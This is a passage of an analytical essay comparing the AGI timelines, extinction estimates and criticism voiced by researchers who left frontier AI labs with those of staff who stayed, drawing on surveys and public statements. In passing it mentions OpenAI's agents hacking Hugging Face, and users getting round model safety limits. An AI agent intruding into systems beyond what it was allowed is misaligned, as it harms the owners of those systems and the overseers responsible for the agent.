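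Many researchers who did not change jobs also shortened their forecasts that year. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so Aschenbrenner could have shortened his forecast without learning anything secret. However, the surveys did not follow the same individuals, and his date ended up much earlier than the typical respondent's.

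His risk estimate is harder to compare. In the introduction to the 2024 series, he warned that things could "easily go off the rails" during rapid progress, but gave no percentage. In both texts, he called controlling very capable AI a solvable problem.

His criticism is the best example of silencing among these cases. By his own account, he told OpenAI's leaders and some board members in 2023 that its security was far too weak. After leaving, he made much the same complaint publicly, writing that the leading labs "treat security as an afterthought". He also told Patel that OpenAI had recruited staff by promising to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to long-term safety research, and then had not kept the promise.

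He was free to say this partly because, like Kokotajlo, he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. He was just short of the date when his first equity would vest, and he said OpenAI still offered him that equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed. Even so, he wrote in the essays that he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. If that is accurate, he could publish his conclusions but not any confidential evidence he had for them.

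### Brundage's gradual break with OpenAI

Brundage was still an OpenAI employee when he published *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think this was controversial among OpenAI's leaders. He thanked Altman and Kwon, among others, for comments on earlier versions. The essay is therefore better evidence of what a senior employee could say with his bosses reading than of what he would say after leaving.

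Brundage said publishing limits were one reason he left OpenAI. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules and thought some limits reasonable, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". Fortune (2024) linked this to an earlier dispute in which Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly faulted OpenAI. Brundage also said that being close to colleagues had probably biased him. Such bias would affect what he believed as well as what he published.

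Brundage's essay gives no median date for AGI. He expected AI to make a comfortable early retirement possible within years, not decades, and thought that within the next few years at most, dozens of companies would have systems capable of causing catastrophes. Two months later he and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, published a bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 that it would, against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. Those odds make sense only for someone who is at least 91 per cent confident of winning, or who thinks the publicity is worth the expected loss. The bet is more specific than the essay, but both imply very fast progress.

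Brundage's opinion of gradual release hardly changed either. In 2019 he worked on the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which the company put out in stages, starting with a small version, because it feared misuse. In March 2025 OpenAI published a document that attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly, and contrasted this with its current practice of releasing models step by step. Brundage objected on X that the GPT-2 release had itself been gradual, and accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He was defending work he had done as an employee, but he would have found it much harder to make that accusation while still employed there.

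### Criticism changes more than forecasts

These cases are a small test of the idea that leaving brings out accusations more than forecasts. Kokotajlo's public timeline did not change when he left, Aschenbrenner had apparently formed his by late 2023, and Brundage was already predicting enormous change within years. But all three criticised OpenAI more sharply in public after they left, as did Robinson, who gave no date for AGI before or after.

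Changes in a forecast and changes in an accusation can't be measured on the same scale, but a cruder comparison is whether each view was public before the person left. Kokotajlo's date was, but the accusation of "recklessly racing" apparently was not. Alex Turner is an exception, because he attacked Google's contract with the Pentagon before he resigned from DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton is a partial exception in the other direction, because he announced a shorter timeline at about the time he left Google.

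Some of the additional criticism was probably new rather than something the leavers had suppressed. Kokotajlo had not seen OpenAI's exit terms while he was forecasting AI progress for the company, and its demand that he sign them gave him a new grievance. Brundage had been gone for months when OpenAI published the document that annoyed him.

### Why a view might shift after leaving

Views can also change for reasons unrelated to leaving, so it helps to compare a leaver with someone who did not leave a lab over the same months. The AI Futures Project published a similar history for Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote AI 2027 and did not come to it from a frontier lab.

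| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | 23 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 4 |

Kokotajlo resigned between the dates in the third and fourth rows. His median did not change between them, while Lifland's moved six years earlier. Kokotajlo's had little room to move earlier, but the comparison gives no sign that leaving made him more alarmed. Between April 2025 and January 2026, both men moved their forecasts later, Kokotajlo by about two and a half years and Lifland by about three and a half. Both seem to have been responding to slower progress than they had expected and to changes in the model they used,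 so the shift doesn't look specific to former OpenAI staff.

Lifland is an imperfect comparison because he and Kokotajlo worked together and influenced each other. Kokotajlo said he moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. They asked when AI would reach the top scores on tests of research skill and how much longer it would then need to handle real work. Kokotajlo added that a slowdown in the gains from pretraining had probably shaped his intuitions, and people still at the labs could have drawn the same lesson.

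Lifland thinks he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had guarded against this influence by assuming that people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines or selected for them, and his median was 2060. A year later he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on two standard tests, MATH and MMLU, and he moved his median to 2050. His suspicion may have been reasonable, but his own forecast was still inaccurate.

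If a few months among new colleagues can shift a careful forecaster's dates by a year or two, former lab staff who join safety nonprofits are presumably open to the same influence, as are people who join labs. Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's dates both moved earlier around the time they arrived at OpenAI, though ChatGPT's release makes it hard to separate the effect of colleagues from that of events.

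Leavers may also want to justify a costly decision. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each choose one of two to keep, and asked them to rate the appliances again. They tended to rate the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower, as if persuading themselves that they had chosen well. On this view, someone who believes they have given up most of their family's wealth to leave a lab has a strong motive to conclude that the lab is dangerous.

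Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in such experiments in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). A first rating is a rough measure, and the choice reveals more about what the person already liked, so the ratings can spread apart even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing what people said before and after resigning has the same problem. A researcher who criticises a lab mildly in March, resigns in April and condemns it in May may have come to dislike it more, or may have disliked it just as much in March.

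Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI moved back by more than three years, even after he had put 2027 in the title of his best-known work. He had expected to lose his equity by leaving, and self-justification would be expected to make him surer that disaster was close. If he was justifying his decision to himself, it didn't shorten his timeline, but it could still have affected how harshly he judged OpenAI.

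People who leave a lab can still have a financial reason to keep the same forecast. When Aschenbrenner published his essays, he was launching an investment firm based on the premise that AI would advance very fast, with backing from Patrick and John Collison and others. The Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky* reports that his fund grew from $100 million to $40 billion before he lost most of it in 2026. Anthropic is still one of the fund's largest holdings, and he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive.

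According to Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate*, he still put AGI at around 2027 or 2028 in his investor letter of 28 November 2026. Delo's *Nemški genij pri UI izgubil 30 milijard dolarjev* reports that he also told the New Yorker that AI progress would speed up five- to tenfold in 2027. He may simply be confident, since a loss on chip shares is little evidence about when AGI will arrive. But he left OpenAI for a job that rewards predicting that AGI will come soon at least as much, so leaving did not make him a disinterested forecaster.

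Brundage once argued that forecasting timelines wasn't the best use of effective altruists' time, because many good policies don't depend on the exact date. By the time he left, he thought most policymakers would act only if they saw the situation as urgent. He also noted that people often dismiss industry's warnings as hype. Someone who thinks this will talk more about short timelines after leaving, and more people will believe them, even if their own forecast hasn't changed.

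### The private views that nobody recorded

Researchers don't publish most of what they think while at a lab. Kokotajlo posted his numbers online while still employed, so his case, like Turner's, is a poor guide to colleagues who said nothing. A researcher who kept quiet about a five-year timeline for three years would leave the same public record as one who adopted it the week after resigning. The evidence for Aschenbrenner's private criticism comes largely from Aschenbrenner, who has an interest in appearing consistent.

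The exit date is also an imprecise dividing line, because people often decide to leave months before they do and may speak more freely once they have decided. Kokotajlo was thinking of leaving by late 2023, though his move to 2027 came a year before that. Robinson may already have been planning to leave when he expressed doubts publicly, a month before the news that he had left. Treating such statements as normal employee speech makes the change at exit look smaller than it was. Brundage wrote that he was sure his opinions would change once he had time to process six years at OpenAI, so a comparison that stops a month after an exit could miss much of the effect.

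Current staff could create better evidence now. An employee could write down a timeline, a risk estimate and an opinion of the lab, then publish only a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents and that no altered version would match. After leaving, the employee could release the file, and anyone could check that it was the original. Staff would need to leave out confidential results and might still want a lawyer's advice, since Aschenbrenner says OpenAI treated a planning date as a secret.

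## How former staff compare with colleagues who stayed

Until somebody opens such a file, the best guide to what lab staff privately believe is what they tell pollsters and reporters anonymously. If the people who resigned and spoke up are typical, their views should fall within the range of those anonymous answers. In the earlier arithmetic, the gap between the two groups is $b + c - r$, where $b$ is how unusual the leavers already were, $c$ is how far leaving changed their minds and $r$ is how much they still hold back.

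### Anthropic's poll of its own staff

Anthropic surveyed its employees from 9 to 12 August 2026 and received 1,334 responses. NDTV reported that about 91 per cent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the 10,980 US adults whom the polling company Morning Consult surveyed that month. Staff also expected AI to be able to do 75 per cent of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected it to be able to do 28 per cent of theirs.

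Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published the survey results as *The AI Expectations Gap*. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, respondents judged eight tasks ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among staff, 96 per cent thought AI would manage at least seven of the eight by 2030, and nine in ten thought it would carry out a research study on its own by 2027. For each task, at most 2 per cent of staff thought AI would never manage it, compared with 19 to 40 per cent of US adults, depending on the task.

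Neither NDTV nor TecnoAndroid gives a response rate, but Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so roughly a quarter of them took part. The poll was open for only four days in August, one of them a Sunday, and probably missed people on holiday as well as those who find the subject tedious. Suppose the quarter who answered expected unusually fast progress. For the whole staff to match the American public's 39 per cent, the percentage $x$ of the others who expect a Nobel-level discovery would have to satisfy

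$$0.25 \times 91 + 0.75\,x = 39$$

which gives about 22. It is hard to believe that three-quarters of Anthropic's staff are that much more sceptical than the general public. The true figure for the company may be below 91 per cent, but it is almost certainly well above 39.

The bigger worry is that Anthropic polled its own staff, about three months before its shares began trading. Employees who own stock may have had a small reason to exaggerate, and sceptical employees may have wondered whether managers could trace their answers.

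Anthropic has also relied on staff opinion for a safety decision. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the company judged its Opus 4.6 model unable to replace entry-level researchers easily, and therefore low-risk in that respect, mainly on the basis of a survey of 16 employees. Both times the answers suited the company, which wanted to reassure people about a current model in February and to prepare them for future ones in August. The two sets of answers are also consistent. In August only about a quarter of staff thought that a current system could design, run and publish a study as a qualified professional would, so most seem to believe that today's models fall short but soon will not.

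About a quarter of US adults gave the same answer about current systems. TecnoAndroid takes this as evidence that privileged access doesn't explain why staff expect so much more by 2030, because people with better access should also judge the present differently. This isn't conclusive, because someone who has watched several generations of models arrive inside a lab might rate the latest one much as outsiders do and still expect faster improvement. Some of the adults who think AI can already publish a study may also not know how hard that is.

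The kind of work people do and how much they use AI account for only 12 points of the 47-point gap between US workers and Anthropic's staff. Americans in computing, engineering and science expect AI to be able to do 33 per cent of their work by 2030, and those who use it regularly expect 40 per cent. The rest of the gap could be because of what staff see at work, including unreleased models, or because people who expect fast progress are keener to join Anthropic.

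People who leave Anthropic keep these expectations. If a former employee's predicted date startles a newspaper reader, that may be because people at the labs have different expectations than everyone else, rather than because the former employee disagrees with their old colleagues.

### How leavers' dates compare

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was the end of 2030. The median Anthropic respondent thought that by the same date AI could do 95 per cent of the work of developing a new AI model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, which relays a Business Insider report. The two milestones differ, and the last 5 per cent might take the longest. Still, Kokotajlo, the best-known pessimist among former OpenAI staff, does not seem to expect faster progress than a typical Anthropic employee.

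A simple calculation shows what such percentages imply. If AI takes over a share $f$ of the hours that a job requires, and does that part almost instantly, the person doing the rest can get through

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as much work. At the 28 per cent that US workers expect, this comes to 1.4 times as much. At 75 per cent it is four times, and at 95 per cent it is twenty.

Aschenbrenner predicts that AI progress will speed up five- to tenfold in 2027. If labour were the only constraint, AI would have to do 80 to 90 per cent of the labs' work that year, and because experiments also need computing power, the share would have to be higher. The typical Anthropic respondent expects AI to do slightly more than 80 to 90 per cent of the work by the end of 2030. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the change up to three years sooner than they do, though the gap is smaller if they expect most of it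 to come early. His forecast is on the fast side for an insider, but it would be familiar to people at Anthropic.

Staff also expected faster economic growth than their employer's published scenarios describe. Anthropic's researchers used the answers to infer the economic growth that people expected in 2030. The median was 17.1 per cent a year for staff and 5.4 per cent for US adults, compared with actual US growth of 2.2 per cent in 2025. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes three scenarios, and in the most extreme, growth reaches 15 per cent and AI outperforms people at nearly all knowledge work. Most staff expected US unemployment to pass 12 per cent by 2030, up from 4.2 per cent now, though 95 per cent also thought that Anthropic itself would employ more people within a year.

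No other frontier lab is known to have published a comparable poll. Anthropic's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" at three times the rate of OpenAI's, so they may well be unusual, and the result may not hold at Google or Meta.

### The dates that lab leaders announce

The people who run AI labs regularly predict that AGI is near, so nobody needs to leave a lab to say so. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, down from three to five, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). That would be 2028 or 2029, earlier than Kokotajlo's January median. Alex Turner, who worked under Hassabis and quit because he disagreed with Google, told NDTV that the estimate matched his own.

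Other leaders have been making such statements for years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. A few weeks earlier, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. According to Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii*, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told an audience at Oxford University that AI could help people make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize within 12 months. Anthropic writes on the page introducing the institute behind the staff poll that extremely powerful AI "is coming far sooner than many think".

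An employee who publishes a short timeline is repeating what the company already tells investors, recruits and governments. Some staff may have even shorter timelines. Turner said that some experts inside the labs think AGI could come within nine months. His claim is second-hand and he didn't name anyone, but if he is right, the shortest timelines belong to people who haven't left.

Slow progress is the harder prediction to express at Anthropic. About 120 of the 1,334 respondents did not expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. To say so in public, they would have to contradict their employer and nine in ten of the colleagues who answered.

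Former staff's views on timelines fall within the range held by colleagues who stayed, and some are on its cautious side. Labs silencing current staff and people with unusual views choosing to leave both seem to have little effect here. The main selection probably happened earlier, when people who expected AGI soon decided to work at a lab.

### Estimates of extinction

None of the coverage of Anthropic's poll mentions a question about extinction, so any comparison of risk has to rely on individuals who have given their own estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the odds people cite as 10 per cent, 20 per cent and "sometimes far higher". The table shows who gave some of these estimates. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* gives Amodei's, and NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species* gives those of Hinton and Elon Musk, who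 runs xAI.

| Person | Position | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lila Ibrahim | Current, Google DeepMind | "Not zero" | Extinction |
| Jack Clark | Current, Anthropic | Above zero | Extinction |
| Elon Musk | Current, xAI | 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Current, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Current, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
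| Dario Amodei | Current, Anthropic | 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Sara Hooker | Former, Google | Not a credible risk | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Former, Google | 10–20% | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving | Former, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction |
| Jacob Coxon | Former, OpenAI and Anthropic | More likely than not | Losing control of AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former, OpenAI | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity |

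The two groups' estimates overlap between 10 and 20 per cent, and only former staff go to 50 or higher. But several current staff gave only a minimum. Hubinger's "over 10 per cent" could mean 12 or 60, and he may have chosen the phrase because it commits him to less. Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that anything more precise than "not zero" would be guessing. She and Clark speak for their companies, much as OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer did in New York, so the low estimates from current staff partly reflect a reluctance to give numbers.

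The estimates above 50 per cent could reflect pressure on current staff to keep quiet, if some of them hold similar views but prefer to publish only a minimum estimate. They could equally arise because people with such views are more likely to leave, or because high estimates attract more publicity. Without anonymous figures from current staff, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

Staff who say that AI might cause extinction are hardly departing from their employers' public positions. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic devoted 94 of the 335 pages of its stock market prospectus to warnings, including one that AI could threaten humanity's existence, NDTV reports. Investors can sue over a danger that a prospectus leaves out, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how worried the managers are.

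Some former staff are calmer than the people who run the labs. One is Hooker, who worked at Google before co-founding the AI company Adaption. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she asks why the debate is "so centered on this one future event" when misinformation and badly supervised agents are already doing harm. She recalls that Altman thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and says the model now seems quaint.

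### Insiders who laughed at the warnings

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, the BBC reported that many people in the industry did not share his fears. It spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some answered the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the report, identifies three of them.

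A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon there thought his fears exaggerated, because Coxon offered little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. His objection works best against someone who claims that disaster is certain. Hubinger claims a probability above 10 per cent, which is consistent with disaster being avoidable, though Fraser could fairly ask what evidence supports a figure that high.

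Rishub Jain spent seven years at DeepMind and left this year to found Sampura Research, an AI safety company. He said that people joke partly because the warnings are old, and that staff at AI companies had not just discovered that AI might kill everyone. He said some of the people laughing have heard the argument many times and may even accept part of it. He also said that experts' views are more nuanced than the public argument, and pointed to concrete problems such as users and hackers getting round a model's safety limits.

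Two of these three people had already left the companies concerned, so the report is weak evidence that calm staff stay while alarmed ones leave. It is better evidence for the publicity filter. The former OpenAI employee worked at the same lab as Coxon and reached the opposite conclusion, but Coxon's thread drew more than 110 million views on X, while the other person appears unnamed in one news story.

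Several people are also far too few to show what is typical. The BBC presumably looked for sceptics and found them, as Axios did with worried staff two months later. As far as the Albanian account shows, none of the BBC's sources came from Anthropic, so it is also possible that most Meta staff laugh and most Anthropic staff don't.

### What surveys of the wider field add

Several organisations have surveyed AI researchers in general, who are easier to reach than lab employees. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, respondents gave a median estimate of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. According to SMARTmania, the results came out only in September 2026.

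A mean so far above the median shows that some respondents gave very high figures, and it also limits how many did. At least half of the respondents answered 10 per cent or more. If everyone else answered zero, and a share $q$ of all respondents answered 70 per cent while the rest of the upper half answered exactly 10, then

$$10\,(0.5 - q) + 70\,q = 18$$

and $q$ is about 0.22. At most 22 per cent of respondents can therefore have matched Kokotajlo, and the real share is probably much smaller, because few people answer in such a tidy pattern. His estimate is high for the field as a whole, while Hubinger's minimum sits at its median.

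Earlier rounds of the AI Impacts survey invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, which left out many lab engineers who don't publish. The headline figures combine respondents from universities and companies, so they don't show whether the two groups differ. The respondents also answered 19 months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Answers varied with the wording of the question too. In the 2023 round, the median was 5 per cent when AI Impacts asked about AI advances in general and 10 per cent when it asked about people's inability to control advanced AI. That difference is as large as many of the disagreements between leavers and their colleagues.

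The Forecasting Research Institute got much lower numbers in its 2022 tournament. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on ordinary forecasting questions, put it at about 0.4 per cent. Months of argument between the groups barely changed either figure. The institute counted only extinction and set a deadline, whereas AI Impacts included severe disempowerment, but those differences can't easily explain a gap of more than twentyfold between the superforecasters' median and AI Impacts' median.

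The institute has since set up a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. In its first results, in 2025, it reported no systematic difference between these groups' forecasts. This suggests that working in industry doesn't by itself produce unusual forecasts, but most of the questions were about AI progress and its effects, so the finding is less informative about forecasts of extinction. Also, only some of the panel's industry members work at frontier labs.

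Researchers' opinions about policy seem fairly close to the leavers'. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That total combines people who want a modest delay with people who want a ban, but Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo still agree with the majority on the broad question of whether development should slow.

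Responsible AI UK reached a much calmer conclusion in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". The researchers' concerns included misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and lost jobs (7.1 per cent). One respondent wrote that they did not fear a rogue superintelligence, only how armed forces and profit-hungry companies use much more "stupid" AI.

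These surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. A researcher asked for their main concern will probably name a harm they have seen, such as fake news. The same researcher might put the probability of extinction at 10 per cent and want the labs to slow down. A reporter who picks just one of these three answers can make researchers look either terrified or indifferent.

Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. If he is right, agreement between leavers and their old colleagues shows only that both absorbed the same story. Turner told NDTV that fame doesn't make someone a good forecaster, citing Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who in 2015 compared fear of killer AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Turner's argument applies to former employees as well as to famous sceptics. Polls of staff can settle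 whether a leaver is typical of a lab, but not whether the lab is right.

The typical alarmed leaver therefore has less unusual views on risk than the most quoted one. An estimate of 10 to 20 per cent would surprise few people at Anthropic or in the AI Impacts sample. Few current staff publicly give a figure of 50 per cent or more, and such figures are uncommon in the wider field. The superforecasters would think even 10 per cent far too high.

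### Criticism of the employer

Former staff differ most from what their colleagues publish when they criticize the labs. Turner told NDTV that "OpenAI has been very bad for the world overall" and that Anthropic should also slow down more on its own. Irving told Reuters that the labs exaggerate how much they depend on one another to slow down, and that they could just stop. Irving's position goes further than that of Amodei, who called for the industry to slow down together, and it contradicts the belief that a rival would do worse.

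Some of this doesn't require leaving the company. Turner was criticising competitors of his former employer, and no agreement with Google plainly forbids that. A Google employee who said the same might still have to answer to the communications department if a newspaper reported that Google thinks its main rival is bad for the world.

Hubinger, by contrast, agreed with Coxon about the danger but defended Anthropic. Current staff seem more comfortable making demands that apply to the whole industry. Mesazhi reports that more than 100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking for outside evaluators who are meaningfully independent of the companies they examine. Anthropic had said it would use evaluators from Faculty, an AI company that Accenture owns, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the BBC a date for letting outside evaluators in. The signatories could sensibly object to such arrangements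 without accusing any one lab of bad faith.

The anonymous sources who spoke to Axios in November sounded much more like former staff. This suggests that some people inside the labs share the leavers' criticism, and that the two groups differ more in whether they speak under their own names than in what they think. However, there were few sources, and some may have already left.

People who don't fear extinction criticise the labs too. Hooker asked why Altman and Amodei don't act on their concerns when they control the technology, and objected to companies that think only they are responsible enough to continue and want everyone else to stop. Her complaint resembles Irving's, although she thinks extinction isn't a credible risk and he thinks it is about as likely as not. A former employee's low opinion of a lab therefore doesn't reliably show how high they think the risk is, and a risk estimate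 that seems too high isn't a good reason to dismiss their criticism.

It is unknown how many current staff agree with any of this, though many are willing to answer surveys. Anthropic's August survey got 1,334 answers in four days. One extra question, about whether the company was acting responsibly, would have measured the view that matters most here to within about three percentage points, leaving aside the people who didn't answer. Anthropic has published some uncomfortable opinions before. Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews about how AI was changing their work, reported concern as well as hope. But in August the company was preparing to sell shares, so it had little reason to ask about its own responsibility and even less to publish the result.

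## Departures by people who expect AGI later

About one in eleven of the Anthropic employees who answered the August poll did not expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Departures by people with such doubts help test whether leaving a frontier lab selects for particular views. If any serious disagreement with a lab's strategy makes people more likely to leave, the lab should lose those who think it has chosen the wrong method as well as those who think it is moving too fast. If only the alarmed leave, former staff as a group will make AGI sound closer and more dangerous than the average employee thinks it is.

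The check only works with people who have left a frontier lab. That excludes some of the best-known sceptics, such as Gary Marcus, who bet against Brundage but has never worked at one. Someone who believes that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting text) will never reach AGI doesn't necessarily count either, because they may still expect another method to reach it within a few years.

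### What LeCun said while he worked at Meta

The best-documented doubter is Yann LeCun. He joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to set up its AI research lab, FAIR, and later became chief AI scientist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

LeCun publicly criticised the industry's favourite methods while he worked at Meta. His slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024 (LeCun, 2024) carry Meta's name and the line "Machine Learning sucks! (compared to humans and animals)". Griffin's *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’* reported that he wrote much the same in a presentation at a Meta event. Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (October 2024) described him encouraging young graduates to look beyond language models.

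LeCun's dates were vague but not especially late, and he differed from the heads of rival labs much more in his opinion of their method than in his timeline. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* reported in 2024 that he thought human-level AI would probably take many years, if not a full decade. When OpenAI's o3 model later set off talk that AGI had nearly arrived, he told a panel in Washington that it was still several years away, though not decades, according to The Decoder. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was still giving "five to 10 years" in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.

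LeCun was just as open about risk. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that AI needs no special safety provisions. He compared it to the jet engine, which engineers made reliable over decades by improving the design.

Working at Meta did almost nothing to keep LeCun from stating his forecasts. But he is a poor guide to other Meta employees who doubted that AGI was near, because he had a professorship at New York University and a reputation that didn't depend on Meta. A junior engineer with the same opinion risked much more by stating it.

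### World models and the case against language models

LeCun wants AI developers to build world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and plan with those predictions. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he describes one as a function that takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

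Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and the system learns $f$ from data such as video. To plan, it imagines a sequence of actions, applies $f$ once for each, and compares the predicted final state $s_T$ with a goal $g$. It then chooses the sequence that brings the two closest together:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} d(s_T, g)$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two states are. A robot that has to move a full cup of coffee across a table could predict that a hard push would spill it, and push gently without ever having spilled one.

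The difficulty is learning $f$. A language model handles uncertainty by giving a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, which is practical because its vocabulary has perhaps a hundred thousand entries. There are far too many possible video frames to list in the same way. Even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, can take about $10^{616}$ forms, and LeCun calls a probability distribution over all possible video frames "mathematically intractable".

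His answer is to predict less. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, one network, the encoder $E$, turns each observation into a summary, and another, the predictor $P$, forecasts the next summary from the current one. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is what the system sees now and $y$ is what it sees after action $a$. The encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the exact ripples in the coffee, and keep the position of the cup. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking any of its molecules. The danger is that the encoder gives the same summary for every input. The error then falls to zero although the system has learned nothing, a failure that LeCun calls collapse.

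He also objects that a pure language model doesn't search for the actions that would achieve a goal, so developers have to train it on every kind of situation it may meet. He adds that because people can ask an unlimited number of questions, training will always miss some, and the model may answer those with nonsense.

Some current systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, and they can test a program by running it or check whether a proof is valid. LeCun accepts that this is a kind of search but says these systems are "no longer pure LLMs". His claim that language models can't reach human-level intelligence is therefore narrower than it sounds, since a lab could reach that level with a system he would no longer call a language model.

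The argument is also strongest for physical work. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. That is a good reason to expect household robots to be hard to build, but a weaker reason to expect AGI to be far off on OpenAI's definition, because people do much economically valuable work on computers.

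### Why LeCun left

Smith (2025) reported that in November 2025 LeCun told colleagues he planned to leave Meta and start his own company. Olson (2025) took this as a straightforward case of someone leaving because of unusual views, writing in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* that a scientist who thinks the industry is chasing the wrong breakthrough "probably won't last long at a company desperate to catch up with the herd".

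LeCun's own account of his departure is more mixed. In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, then 28, to run a new lab for frontier models, which technically made him LeCun's boss. *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder's summary of LeCun's interview with the Financial Times, reports that he called Wang "inexperienced" and Meta's new recruits "completely LLM-pilled", and said that staying had become "politically difficult". His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, grew out of a FAIR project. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, supported the project, but that conditions became less favourable as the company concentrated on catching up with competitors. LeCun says he told Zuckerberg that he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better"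 elsewhere, and that Zuckerberg suggested they work together (Abdullahi, *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*).

LeCun's views had not changed much, but Meta's strategy had. In 2024 FAIR was turning towards world models, so LeCun, its chief scientist, could criticise language models without contradicting the research he led. By the autumn of 2025 Meta was spending heavily to catch up on language models, and his opinion had become awkward. Exit selection can therefore remove people whose views have stayed the same when a lab's strategy changes.

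LeCun also said he was sure that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, "would like me to not tell the world" that language models are a dead end. This fits the idea that pessimistic forecasts are the awkward ones to voice inside a lab, but he had already been making that claim publicly for years.

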